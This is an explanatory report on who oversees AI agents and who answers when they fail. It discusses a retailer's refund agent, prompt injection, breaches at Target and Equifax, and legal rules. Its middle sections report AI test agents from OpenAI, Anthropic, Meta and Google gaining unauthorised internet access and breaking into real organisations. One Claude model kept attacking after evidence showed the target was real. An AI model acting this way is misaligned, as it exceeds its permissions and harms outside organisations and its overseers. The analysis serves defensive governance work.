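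Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could supply some of the missing facts, such as what the team did with its observation in May.

### How much clearer do the warnings look now?

On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report saying that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and a public summary saying that they "should have". The report's wording is consistent with staff having acted reasonably on what they knew, but the summary's comes closer to admitting a mistake.

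The June alert looks clearer in hindsight than it was, because we now know that the agents went on to attack another company. At the time, the on-call staff saw odd behaviour in a test that was supposed to produce attacks, and they had probably seen plenty of strange behaviour that came to nothing. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated that summer, so nobody can tell how much this one should have stood out.

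This defence is weaker for May, because the team saw agents using the internet without permission. The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* criticises OpenAI for taking no decisive action after that. The defence is also weaker for July 5, because responders knew the service had suffered a serious compromise, but the tests resumed two days later.

Other commentators disagree about what kind of failure this was. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes a failure of safeguards in a test with limited protections, and presents this as somewhat reassuring. Engadget is right that the agents ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In OpenAI's later experiments,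 a customer product's standard instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. But while a weak test environment can explain how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why the tests were still running in July.

The staff could have justified a pause without predicting the attack. Suppose pausing the run on June 27 would have delayed testing by one day, and a serious incident would delay research by 30 days. A pause would then be worthwhile if it had more than a one in 30 chance of preventing such an incident, even before counting harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to accept many unnecessary pauses, but most would have caused little disruption because the test served no customers.

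## How do these gaps help attackers?

Accidents reveal only by chance that neither staff nor automated controls are performing a duty. Attackers can search for these gaps and repeatedly exploit any they find.

Suppose someone emails the retailer's refund agent, gives a customer's name and order number, and asks for a $240 refund on a pair of headphones, paid to a new card. The filter checks the amount and confirms that the order is real and recent. The agent checks the returns policy, which allows the refund. The reviewer sees only refunds above $500, so this one never reaches her. Nobody verifies that the person asking is the customer. When the agent worked only inside the customer's account page, the login verified this. The retailer later let the agent answer emails too, but no one added a new check.

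Honest customers would rarely expose this gap. If one email in 10,000 quotes a stranger's order by mistake, and the retailer gets 1,000 emails a day, it might lose $240 every ten days and never notice. A thief with a list of stolen order numbers could make 100 such requests in a day and take $24,000. Past losses are therefore a poor guide to what a gap could cost. The retailer could easily close the gap by adding a fixed rule that refunds go only to the original card, but somebody has to notice that the rule is needed.

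### A trusted program with two masters

The refund agent has authority to pay out the retailer's money, and it used that authority for someone who had no right to the money. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

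Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would save debugging information. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the directory where it kept those statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging information. He did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. As a result, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

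Hardy asked who was to blame and found no easy answer. The code that saved the debugging information was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became wrong when someone gave the compiler a new permission. To notice this, someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Forbidding the compiler to touch the billing file would have protected only one of several sensitive files. Hardy recalled that the rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Adding a permission tended to make some secure program insecure, and new restrictions broke programs that people used legitimately. Tymshare then let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

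Hardy preferred a capability, which identifies a particular file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but could not do so for the billing file because he would not have that capability.

An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, but a language model receives the retailer's rules, the customer's message and any attached document all as text, and it may follow an instruction that a stranger put in the document. This is called prompt injection. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security software company, predicts that the spread of agents "will proliferate confusable deputies at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

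For the retailer, this could mean that the agent has no general power to issue refunds. When a customer logs in and opens a case about an order, other software would permit the agent to refund that order, to the original card, up to the price paid. A malicious attachment might still lead the agent to attempt a different payment, but the payment would fail. A customer could still lie about a broken coffee machine, because capabilities limit what the agent can do without checking whether a permitted refund is justified. Someone also has to work out which permissions each task needs, and a company in a hurry may prefer to grant one broad permission, like the role Amazon's engineer used.

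### Accounts that outlive their owners

When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually tells someone to close her accounts, but it keeps no files on AI agents. Suppose the retailer tested a second agent for exchanges last spring, gave it a key to the payment system and dropped the project in June. The engineer who ran the test has moved to another team, and the key still works.

Such a key is useful to a thief partly because nobody else uses it. No one will be locked out or see an unfamiliar transaction under their own name, and no one remembers what normal use looked like. Staff who find the key may also leave it in place, because only an owner could tell them whether something still depends on it.

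IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that the accounts and keys agents use often carry high privileges and are hard to inventory and monitor. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that only 46% of organisations in the underlying survey secured such credentials within their AI work. That figure shows widespread neglect, but it doesn't measure how many of the credentials no longer had an owner.

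Forgotten credentials also become more dangerous when attackers can search as quickly as the OpenAI agents, which read hundreds of stored secrets within hours.

### Whose name is in the log?

An AI agent may work through the account of the person it assists. If the retailer's reviewer has such an agent, the log might show that she approved a $2,300 refund at 2:06 p.m. The entry would be the same whether she approved the refund herself, the agent approved it on its own, or a sentence in a customer's attachment prompted the agent to approve it.

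The retailer needs to know which of these happened before it can respond well. Changing the reviewer's password would shut out a thief who had stolen it, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from following instructions in attachments. Meanwhile, the reviewer is the obvious suspect and has no record that could clear her.

Shared accounts also make attacks harder to detect. Security software often looks for behaviour that is unusual for an account. A person who opened 400 customer records in an hour would stand out, but after the assistant has done this every day for a month, the software may treat it as normal. A thief who took over the account could then copy records at the same speed. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends "human attribution and auditability" for agents, meaning that a company should be able to trace an agent's actions to a person. IBM gives no figure for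 how often misleading logs have delayed investigations.

### Target's unanswered alerts

In November and December 2013, thieves stole 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) found that Target's security software had repeatedly warned of the attack. Committee staff relied on press reports and expert analyses and wrote before Target had finished its forensic examination, so their account is less certain than the federal findings on Knight Capital and Uber.

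The attackers reportedly entered with a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and project management. Fazio relied on a free consumer security program that did not provide real-time protection. Target could have required contractors to confirm each login with a code, but a former manager said it rarely did so for small ones. A billing login should not have given the attackers access to the tills. Public reports do not explain how they got from one to the other, but committee staff concluded that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems.

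| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | An assessor certifies that Target meets the card industry's security standards |
| November 12 | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About November 28 | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| November 30 | Attackers install software to carry the data out, and an intrusion detection tool sends urgent alerts |
| December 2 | Stolen data starts to leave, and updated versions of the software trigger more alerts |
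| December 12 | The Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| December 15 | Target removes most of the malicious software |

Based on these dates, Target had about two days to act between the first urgent alerts and the first loss of data. But it learned of the breach from the government, 12 days after those alerts.

The detection tool could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. This may have been a reasonable choice, because the tool might also have deleted files the tills needed during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. But if a company leaves the decision to stop an attack to people, it needs someone who is required to respond to the alert.

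It is unclear whether anyone at Target considered the alerts and dismissed them. They carried the generic name "malware.binary", and committee staff acknowledged that employees might have taken them for false alarms if the tool sent many. Advisen's *Target Missed Chances to Prevent Massive Data Breach* (2014) reports that John Mulligan, Target's finance chief, told the committee the company was re-examining its judgements and asking "whether different judgments may have led to different outcomes". If employees did judge the alerts harmless, Target had people to answer them, but those people misinterpreted them. The certificate from September could not have revealed either a lack of people to answer alerts or a mistake in interpreting them if the assessor checked only that the tools were in place.

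Committee staff analysed the breach using the defence company Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", a list of the steps that an attacker must complete. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Staff named four main points at which Target had missed a chance to do so. If a company had an independent 50% chance of responding at each of four points, an attacker would get past all of them only about 6% of the time. But the chances are not independent if the same overloaded team receives every alert, and additional detection tools add almost nothing if nobody has to respond.

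### Equifax's notice to 400 people

In 2017, attackers stole data on 148 million people, including more than half of American adults, from the credit bureau Equifax. They entered through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component of a website for consumers. The Department of Homeland Security had warned about the flaw on March 8. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told them to install the patch within 48 hours. IT World Canada's *Congress report* recounts that the staff also scanned for vulnerable versions on March 9, but the scan missed the flaw.

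Equifax had therefore given the same duty to people and to software, and neither performed it. An email to 400 people is a weak way to assign work, because each recipient can assume that it concerns someone else. The scan could have caught what the recipients missed, but it found nothing, which may have given the security staff a reason not to follow up with them. A false all-clear similarly led Microsoft's analysts to miss attacks in Bono's phishing trial. It is unknown whether anyone at Equifax reasoned this way.

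Equifax also failed to notice the data leaving, because the digital certificate its software needed to inspect encrypted traffic had expired 19 months earlier. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring systems that were critical to its business, according to the committee's summary, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). A certificate that nobody renews is as hard to notice as a forgotten key that nobody cancels, because an inspection tool that can't read traffic reports nothing suspicious, just as it would if there were no attack.

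The committee's Republican staff called the breach "entirely preventable" and blamed unclear lines of authority, which they said had produced an "execution gap" between writing IT policy and carrying it out. Equifax complained that it had too little time to review the report and disputed many of its factual findings, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). The 48-hour order shows that the company knew at the time what it had to do, so the case that the breach was preventable does not rest on hindsight alone.

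### What recurs with AI agents

Most of the weaknesses at Target and Equifax have close equivalents in companies that run AI agents.

| Weakness | At Target or Equifax | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's access reaches too far | A contractor's billing login led towards the tills | A vendor's plug-in holds a key to the payment system |
| A warning leads to no action | Malware alerts went unanswered | An engineer sees faulty refunds but may not stop them |
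| A check misses part of what it should cover | A scan missed the vulnerable website | Staff use an agent that the security team does not know about |
| A control stops working without a sign | An inspection certificate expired | A filter has no rule for the agent's new habit of offering store credit |

Neither breach has a clear counterpart to the confused deputy problem. The problem matters more for agents because they read strangers' text and can act on it.

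In IBM's (2026) annual study of data breaches, more than 20% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 602 organisations for the study, all of which had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI breaches happen to companies in general. IBM sponsored the survey and analysed the results, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* points out that IBM also sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour.

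Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Some accounts give 97%, the figure from the previous edition, IBM (2025), in which 13% of organisations reported such a breach. It is hard to interpret either percentage without knowing how common these controls are among other organisations.

The 2026 survey also found that only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison. Out of every 100 organisations, about 20 had an AI-related breach, including roughly 18 of the 60 without controls and 2 of the 40 with them. That would put the breach rate at about 31% without controls and 4% with them. The real difference is probably smaller. The two questions may have used different standards, and a company that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper".

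The most common causes of the AI-related breaches were ordinary ones, namely compromised applications, plug-ins or the interfaces that connect them (27%) and badly configured cloud services (another 27%). (*92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, The Decoder's account by Joos (2026), gives about one in five, but IBM's own release gives 27% for each.) This suggests that many companies could prevent AI breaches by maintaining the systems around the model. Prompt injection, a newer weakness, cost its victims $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the survey.

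Staff also use AI tools that their employer has not approved, known as shadow AI. These tools were involved in 43% of security incidents in the survey, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company can't assign anyone to supervise an agent it doesn't know about, so all seven control duties may go unperformed.

### Who is in control of a power grid under attack?

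Similar gaps could do much more harm in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and hospitals. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on how advanced AI changes the security of these systems. One of their concerns is control authority, meaning who or what determines the outcome when a system is under stress or attack. They warn of a gap between nominal and effective control, much like the one between the refund reviewer's authority and her capacity.

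In one invented case, a grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that consults manuals, incident reports and the vendor's notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. An employee who is short of time and has seen too many alerts accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. The attacker doesn't need to break into the grid's controls, because an employee with legitimate authority carries out the action. Afterwards, the grid operator and the vendor are unsure who should investigate and repair the damage.

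Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure companies follow many overlapping rules for safety, privacy, purchasing and cybersecurity, which divide responsibilities differently. This can leave it unclear who approves a model update, who checks where its data came from, who may switch to a manual fallback and who reports an incident. Their review collects mechanisms that can cause harm but does not measure how often they do. Only 40 of the sources concerned control authority, and Thapa and colleagues warn against reading such counts as the frequency of incidents.

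Attackers can also target the people and tools that supervise an AI system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that human oversight therefore "creates a new attack surface".

Thapa and colleagues propose judging defences by the time from the start of an incident to its containment, including the time people take to confirm an alert, understand it, pass it on, get approval and act. By this measure, Target's fast detection tools helped it little. The retailer whose on-call engineer isn't allowed to stop the agent himself would also do badly if someone attacked at two in the morning. If an alert reaches the engineer after a minute but the head of customer service doesn't read his email until seven, the attack runs for five hours, and a detector twice as fast would save only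 30 seconds.

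## Who is responsible when several organisations share the oversight?

Up to four kinds of organisation may supervise parts of one AI system. A provider supplies the model, and a deployer puts it to use. A cloud host runs the computers, and an outside tester may examine the model before release. For the refund agent, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Each organisation can see and change only part of the system, so some duties end up belonging to no one.

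### What a shared-responsibility model leaves to the contract

Cloud companies publish "shared-responsibility models", which set out which security duties they perform and which they leave to customers. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides an AI system into three layers. The platform hosts the model. The application is the software that connects to the platform, including its data sources and plug-ins. Usage covers how an organisation's people work with the system, including the policies and oversight they apply to it.

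The division of duties depends on what the customer buys. A customer who builds a model on rented computers must secure almost everything except the infrastructure. One who builds an application on a hosted model must secure the application and its use. Even a customer who buys a finished product, such as Microsoft's Copilot, has to manage how staff use it and protect the data they put in.

The retailer built its own agent on a hosted model, so it belongs in the middle group. The vendor secures the hosting and supplies general safety controls, while the retailer is responsible for the refund tool, the filter, the reviewer and the engineer. This division is sensible because the vendor can't know what the returns policy allows. But several foreseeable events involve both companies, and the three layers don't specify what each should do.

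| Event | What the vendor can do | What the retailer can do | What the contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version offers store credit more readily | Announce the change | Test it against the filter's rules | How much notice the retailer gets, and whether it can keep the old version |
| The agent starts to misread the returns policy | Examine the model | See the wrong refunds | Who investigates, and which logs each must share |
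| Thieves trick another shop's agent | Notice the attack first | Check its own agent for the same weakness | How soon the vendor must warn the retailer, and whom it calls |
| The agent makes hundreds of wrong payments | Cut off the model | Cut off the agent's access to payments | Whether the vendor may act without asking |
| Customers lose money | Supply records of the model's output | Repay them | Who keeps the evidence, and who bears the cost |

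More detailed schemes have the same difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has five roles: model provider, orchestration service provider, application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider (Virtualization Review, 2026). None of these is an outside tester. The retailer is both an application provider and an AI customer, because it builds the application and uses it. The matrix makes an application provider accountable for controls within its own infrastructure and products, but accountability becomes unclear when a fault in one company's product shows up only in another's records.

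Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, which minimise the responsibility they take on and the expertise they need. The advice is reasonable for a small shop, although Microsoft sells such products. But a shop that buys a finished refund agent sees less of how it works, and customers will still come to the shop when a refund goes wrong.

### Three AI companies and one tester

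In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. All three companies had hired the same outside tester, the Israeli company Irregular. In each case, the model had internet access it was not supposed to have.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic started looking for similar incidents in its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This was false "due to a misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular.

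Anthropic admits that either company could have discovered the mistake by checking the connections before the tests or reading the network logs afterwards. It also says that monitoring the tests as they ran would have revealed the problem sooner. Each company may have thought the other had made sure the environment was closed, as the retailer's reviewer and programmers each thought the other had dealt with photographs. Anthropic hasn't described the misunderstanding in enough detail to confirm this.

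Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so tests with this kind of fault had run for about six months before Anthropic stopped them. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

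Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed. It also asks them to state what the model may and may not touch, and to run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the test if the model goes out of bounds. These rules assign several of the duties that nobody had performed. They would work better if Anthropic also checked that testers follow them, since it once trusted a tester's environment without checking it.

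Meta's account is much shorter. In early August, it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to CTV News. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular said the incident involved neither an escape from the test environment nor a sophisticated attack, according to IBM.

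In September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the test involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one. One of Anthropic's tests had the same flaw. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real service.

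| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who configured the test | Irregular built it, and Anthropic wrote the instructions | Irregular, according to Meta | Irregular |
| Who was watching | Nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic mostly sampled transcripts later | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who or what stopped it | One model stopped itself, and Anthropic halted all its cyber tests in July | Not disclosed | The model, according to Google |
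| What remains undisclosed | The organisations' names, and who was supposed to read the network logs | The company's name and the extent of the damage | The companies' names and the model version |

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic who was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether anyone at either company had seen unusual traffic before July 23. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed these questions. They are good questions because the answers would show whether nobody had the duty to look, or somebody had it and failed to do it.

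### How much of this was the tester's fault?

*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports Irregular as saying that Google's problem was the same one that had affected other AI companies, and that it had fixed all known issues. If the problem was the same, this was a common-cause failure across competitors. Each company might have considered an outside tester an extra safeguard, but relying on the same tester exposed them all to the same mistake.

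The mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked real organisations. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew much of this defence. When its researchers replayed the most worrying case and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

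This revision changes who should answer for the incidents. An open connection in Irregular's environment is partly Irregular's fault, but the company that trained a model is responsible for the model's readiness to ignore evidence of real harm. Meta's statement named Irregular's misconfiguration as the cause and left out the model's behaviour. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good rule for deciding what to repair, because it discourages a company from waiting for its partner to act, but it is less useful for deciding who should compensate a company whose systems a model has broken into.

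Google thought its incidents did not warrant public disclosure because the model had stopped itself and the companies had suffered no harm. It notified the companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the authorities. But other customers of the tester, Irregular, also had an interest in knowing. Irregular says it told all the affected AI companies in late July. If someone had recognised the problem in May and warned them, they could have checked their own tests two months earlier. Google has not made clear when its staff first learned of the breaches, so it is hard to tell whether anyone missed that chance.

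### Ninety-two days before the right people knew

The Medicare case involved an organisation that had not agreed to share oversight with OpenAI. On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

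Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of its agents' activity. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

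| Delay, in Australian time | Days |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI documented it | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. The agency could have checked its inbox more often, but it had no reason to expect that a company's research agent had broken into its portal. OpenAI notified the agency through a channel that made a slow response likely, when it could have telephoned the agency or contacted the government's cybersecurity staff.

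In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the incident should not have happened and that the company should have responded better. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to notify the New South Wales government of another instance of improper access within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, but the claim comes from OpenAI and concerns a single case.

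No one seems likely to face a penalty for the incident. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. It also plans a regulator that could test models and impose penalties. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings.

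Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation as asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty yet, although some news reports said that AI companies would now have to report such incidents immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

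A reporting deadline alone would help only after an incident is discovered. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within 48 hours of discovering it, the government would have received the email 27 days earlier. But OpenAI didn't discover the incident until August, and the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that. A company that doesn't look for incidents would also have nothing to report. A useful rule would therefore require monitoring as well as notification, and name the office that receives the report.

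### What the courts have decided

A customer who loses money usually deals with the deployer, and courts have been unsympathetic to deployers who blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to pay.

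Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

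The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also does not settle what the chatbot's supplier might owe the airline, since the supplier was not a party to the case. But its reasoning fits the refund agent well. If the agent promises a customer $900 and the retailer refuses to pay, the retailer would struggle to argue that the promise was the agent's alone.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns when a supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every application failed. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let most of the case proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, if they had delegated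 the traditional job of rejecting applicants to its software. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not have taken on that job.

In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, who could choose to join. Neither order decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The first order is still useful for understanding divided oversight because it makes a supplier's legal exposure depend on the work its product does. A vendor that supplies the retailer with a general language model is closer to the spreadsheet company, but a vendor selling a service that decided which customers were fraudsters would be closer to Workday.

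### What legislators have required

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out a defence similar to Air Canada's. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the vendor nor the retailer could therefore use that defence.

But AB 316 does not make the retailer or the vendor automatically liable. A defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. The retailer could argue that the vendor's update caused the wrong refunds, and the vendor could reply that the retailer had never tested the update. AB 316 also does not settle Matthias's problem of harms that nobody could have predicted, because defendants can still argue that a harm was unforeseeable.

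Unlike these rules, the EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Its main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that public bodies use to decide on benefits. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar agent that decided who received payments from a city's benefits office probably would.

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

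Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

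These articles address several gaps in the retailer's arrangements. An engineer who understood a fault but could not stop the agent would lack the authority that Article 26 requires. A reviewer with 96 seconds for each decision might lack the support it requires, although the article sets no minimum time. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The law leaves some of the detail to these contracts.

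None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Should the deployer answer for a model it cannot inspect?

There are good reasons to make the deployer the first to answer to customers. The retailer decided to use an agent, set the $500 limit and gave the agent access to payments. It can lower the limit at any time without asking anyone. Customers know the retailer, but they have no contract with the vendor and may never have heard of it. If they had to work out whether the model, the filter or the reviewer had caused a loss, many would give up.

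One objection to holding the retailer responsible is that it can't examine the model or stop the vendor from changing it. Suppose an update causes $400 of wrong refunds at each of 2,000 shops. The total loss is $800,000, and the vendor could have prevented it with a $100,000 test. No shop would spend thousands of dollars investigating a $400 loss. If the shops bear the whole loss, the vendor saves money by skipping the test, unless enough shops notice and leave.

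This argument is strong against making deployers bear the whole loss, but weaker against making them answer to customers. The retailer can repay its customers and then recover money from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. A large retailer might negotiate that right, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, which could limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees. Under that limit, a retailer that pays $300 a month and loses $50,000 would recover at most $3,600.

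The retailer is also still responsible for decisions it could have made differently, even though it can't inspect the model. It can test the agent on old refund cases, limit what the agent may do and refuse to use it where a mistake would be hard to reverse. If it can't judge whether an agent closes accounts fairly, it has a reason not to let the agent close them. The vendor should answer for faults that a customer couldn't find through reasonable testing, and for failing to warn customers about faults it knew of.

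### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems. They also let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto the staff who operate the systems, as in the moral crumple zone.

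Suppose a city's benefits office is considering buying an AI system that wrongly rejects 10% of eligible applicants. Officials might refuse to buy it if it worked alone, but approve it once the supplier adds a caseworker who confirms each rejection. If she corrects only a fifth of the errors, the system still wrongly rejects 8% of eligible applicants, even though adding her removed the officials' main reason for refusing it.

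Green's claim about people's abilities has good support, including Bono's phishing trial. The claim also exposes a weakness in Article 14, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, since it depends on what officials would have done without the rules. Some would have rejected the system, but others would have bought it and run it without a caseworker.

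Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it. This process would be slow and expensive for every shop's chatbot, but it seems proportionate for a system that decides who receives benefits. The demand for evidence could apply more widely at little cost. For example, a retailer that relies on its reviewer to catch false claims could be required to show how many planted ones she catches.

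## How can every duty be given an owner?

Laws and contracts can require oversight, but somebody at the retailer has to decide who looks at photographs and who recovers a double payment. An owner is the named person who must make sure a duty gets done and has the power to change or stop the system. She doesn't have to do the work herself. To give every duty an owner, the retailer has to list its agents, write down what supervising them requires, name people, check that they can do the job, and keep all of this up to date.

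### Start with the keys

The retailer can list its AI agents by recording every account and key that can use the payment system, the customer database and the email server. This is more reliable than asking managers, who would probably name only the refund agent. The search turns up four agents: the refund agent, the programmers' coding agent, the reviewer's assistant (which works through her account) and the exchanges agent, which the retailer abandoned in June but whose key still works.

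The list should also record what each agent can read, change and pay out. At launch, the refund agent could only issue refunds. Managers then let it grant store credit, send replacements and close accounts, adding these powers one at a time.

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) recommended a list like this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to keep a registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The last rule would have shut out the exchanges agent. They also recommend giving each agent a separate identity. If the reviewer's assistant had its own account, the log would show whether the reviewer or the assistant had approved a refund.

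### Duties that someone can fail to perform

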